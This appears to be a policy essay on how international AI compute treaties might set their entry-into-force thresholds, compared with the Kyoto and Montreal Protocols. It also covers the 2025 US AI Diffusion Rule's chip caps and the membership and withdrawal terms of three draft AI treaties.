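The Kyoto Protocol could take effect without Russia as long as the United States seemed likely to join. After the American government rejected it in 2001, the protocol needed Russia, even though Russia's emissions and policy hadn't changed. Russia ratified it in late 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

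The same clause would work differently for AI chips. If a treaty required its members to hold 55% of installed compute, no other state could bring it into force if the United States refused to join. A 55% clause on high-bandwidth memory would depend on South Korea, whatever the United States did.

Kyoto's negotiators also fixed the base year at 1990, so Russia kept its 1990 weight in the treaty even though its emissions had fallen steeply after the Soviet Union collapsed. A fixed base year would go out of date much faster for AI, because chips less than a year old provide most of the world's AI computing power.

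The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven parties with two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. This attribution rule assigns a chemical to the country that uses it, even if another country made it. Applied to AI chips, the rule would credit most of Taiwan's output to the United States, which would meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Only the eleven-party minimum would then stop the treaty from taking effect with the United States as its only party.

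The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also addressed capacity outside the agreement by having members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Those countries therefore had less to gain from refusing to join, and coverage could grow beyond the initial two-thirds as membership expanded.

These percentages don't carry over directly to AI, because the damage from emissions adds up gradually. A climate treaty that covers 55% of emissions can reduce that 55% even if the rest of the world does nothing. Some AI rules work the same way. If a coalition with 90% of the chips makes developers test their models for bias, most users benefit. But if the aim is to prevent a system that would be catastrophic wherever it was built, covering 90% of the chips may achieve nothing, since the other 10% is enough to build it.

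The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited where AI chips could go, with some limits set as shares and others as absolute amounts. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of the American research organisation RAND explains that the rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, adversaries such as China could buy nothing, and most other countries could each import up to about 50,000 H100 chips under ordinary licences. Orders below about 1,700 H100s went through an easier process.

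Large cloud companies from the first group could exceed the country cap if they met security requirements, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the first group and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

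The 7% limit would rise as a company acquired more chips, while the cap of 50,000 H100s would stay the same until the government changed it. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 50,000 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, somewhat more than the 10²⁶ at which the rule began to control the export of model weights. Under the 7% limit, a company with 4 million H100-equivalents could place 280,000 of them in one country, enough for a training run larger than Grok 4's.

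A percentage limit preserves the balance between places, while a fixed limit restricts what any single place can train. But a fixed limit tightens every year relative to the frontier, so countries under it would have had a growing reason to look for other suppliers.

### What draft AI treaties require

Three draft AI treaties set strict limits on training. But none makes its entry into force depend on its members' share of chips, fabs or training runs, at least in the articles on membership and final provisions, where one would expect to find such a condition.

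Scher and colleagues name the essential states instead. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, in which every active decision would need consensus and each member could veto the technical staff's proposals. These rules would make both states pivotal, whatever happened to their shares of frontier AI. The researchers expect that the two could bring in nearly every other state by offering benefits to those that join and imposing sanctions where necessary.

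Taiwan would not be a party in the ordinary sense. The draft's commentary suggests following the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a member of that treaty, but it has promised to respect it and accepts inspections under it. As with Pax Silica, counting only the parties would leave out most advanced wafers, even if inspectors were in every Taiwanese fab.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a companion to that agreement but sets up a different council. Five of the council's 15 seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to states elected by region. France, Russia and the United Kingdom would always have a seat, while major suppliers such as South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to win election.

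Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets the lowest coverage requirement. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Those states could be the United States and China, but they could also be two countries with no AI data centres.

If the treaty needs little coverage to enter into force, no state can hold it up as Russia could have held up Kyoto. But the first members would bind themselves while everyone else remained free to train. Countries with few chips would give up little by joining early, whereas the United States would probably want to know first that China was in.

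The drafts differ most on what happens to a member's chips if it leaves. Scher and colleagues' draft and the companion draft would both require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Under Miotti's treaty, a state could leave after six months and keep everything it had installed. The coalition's coverage would fall by that state's share, and outside capacity would rise by every chip the state had bought while it was a member.
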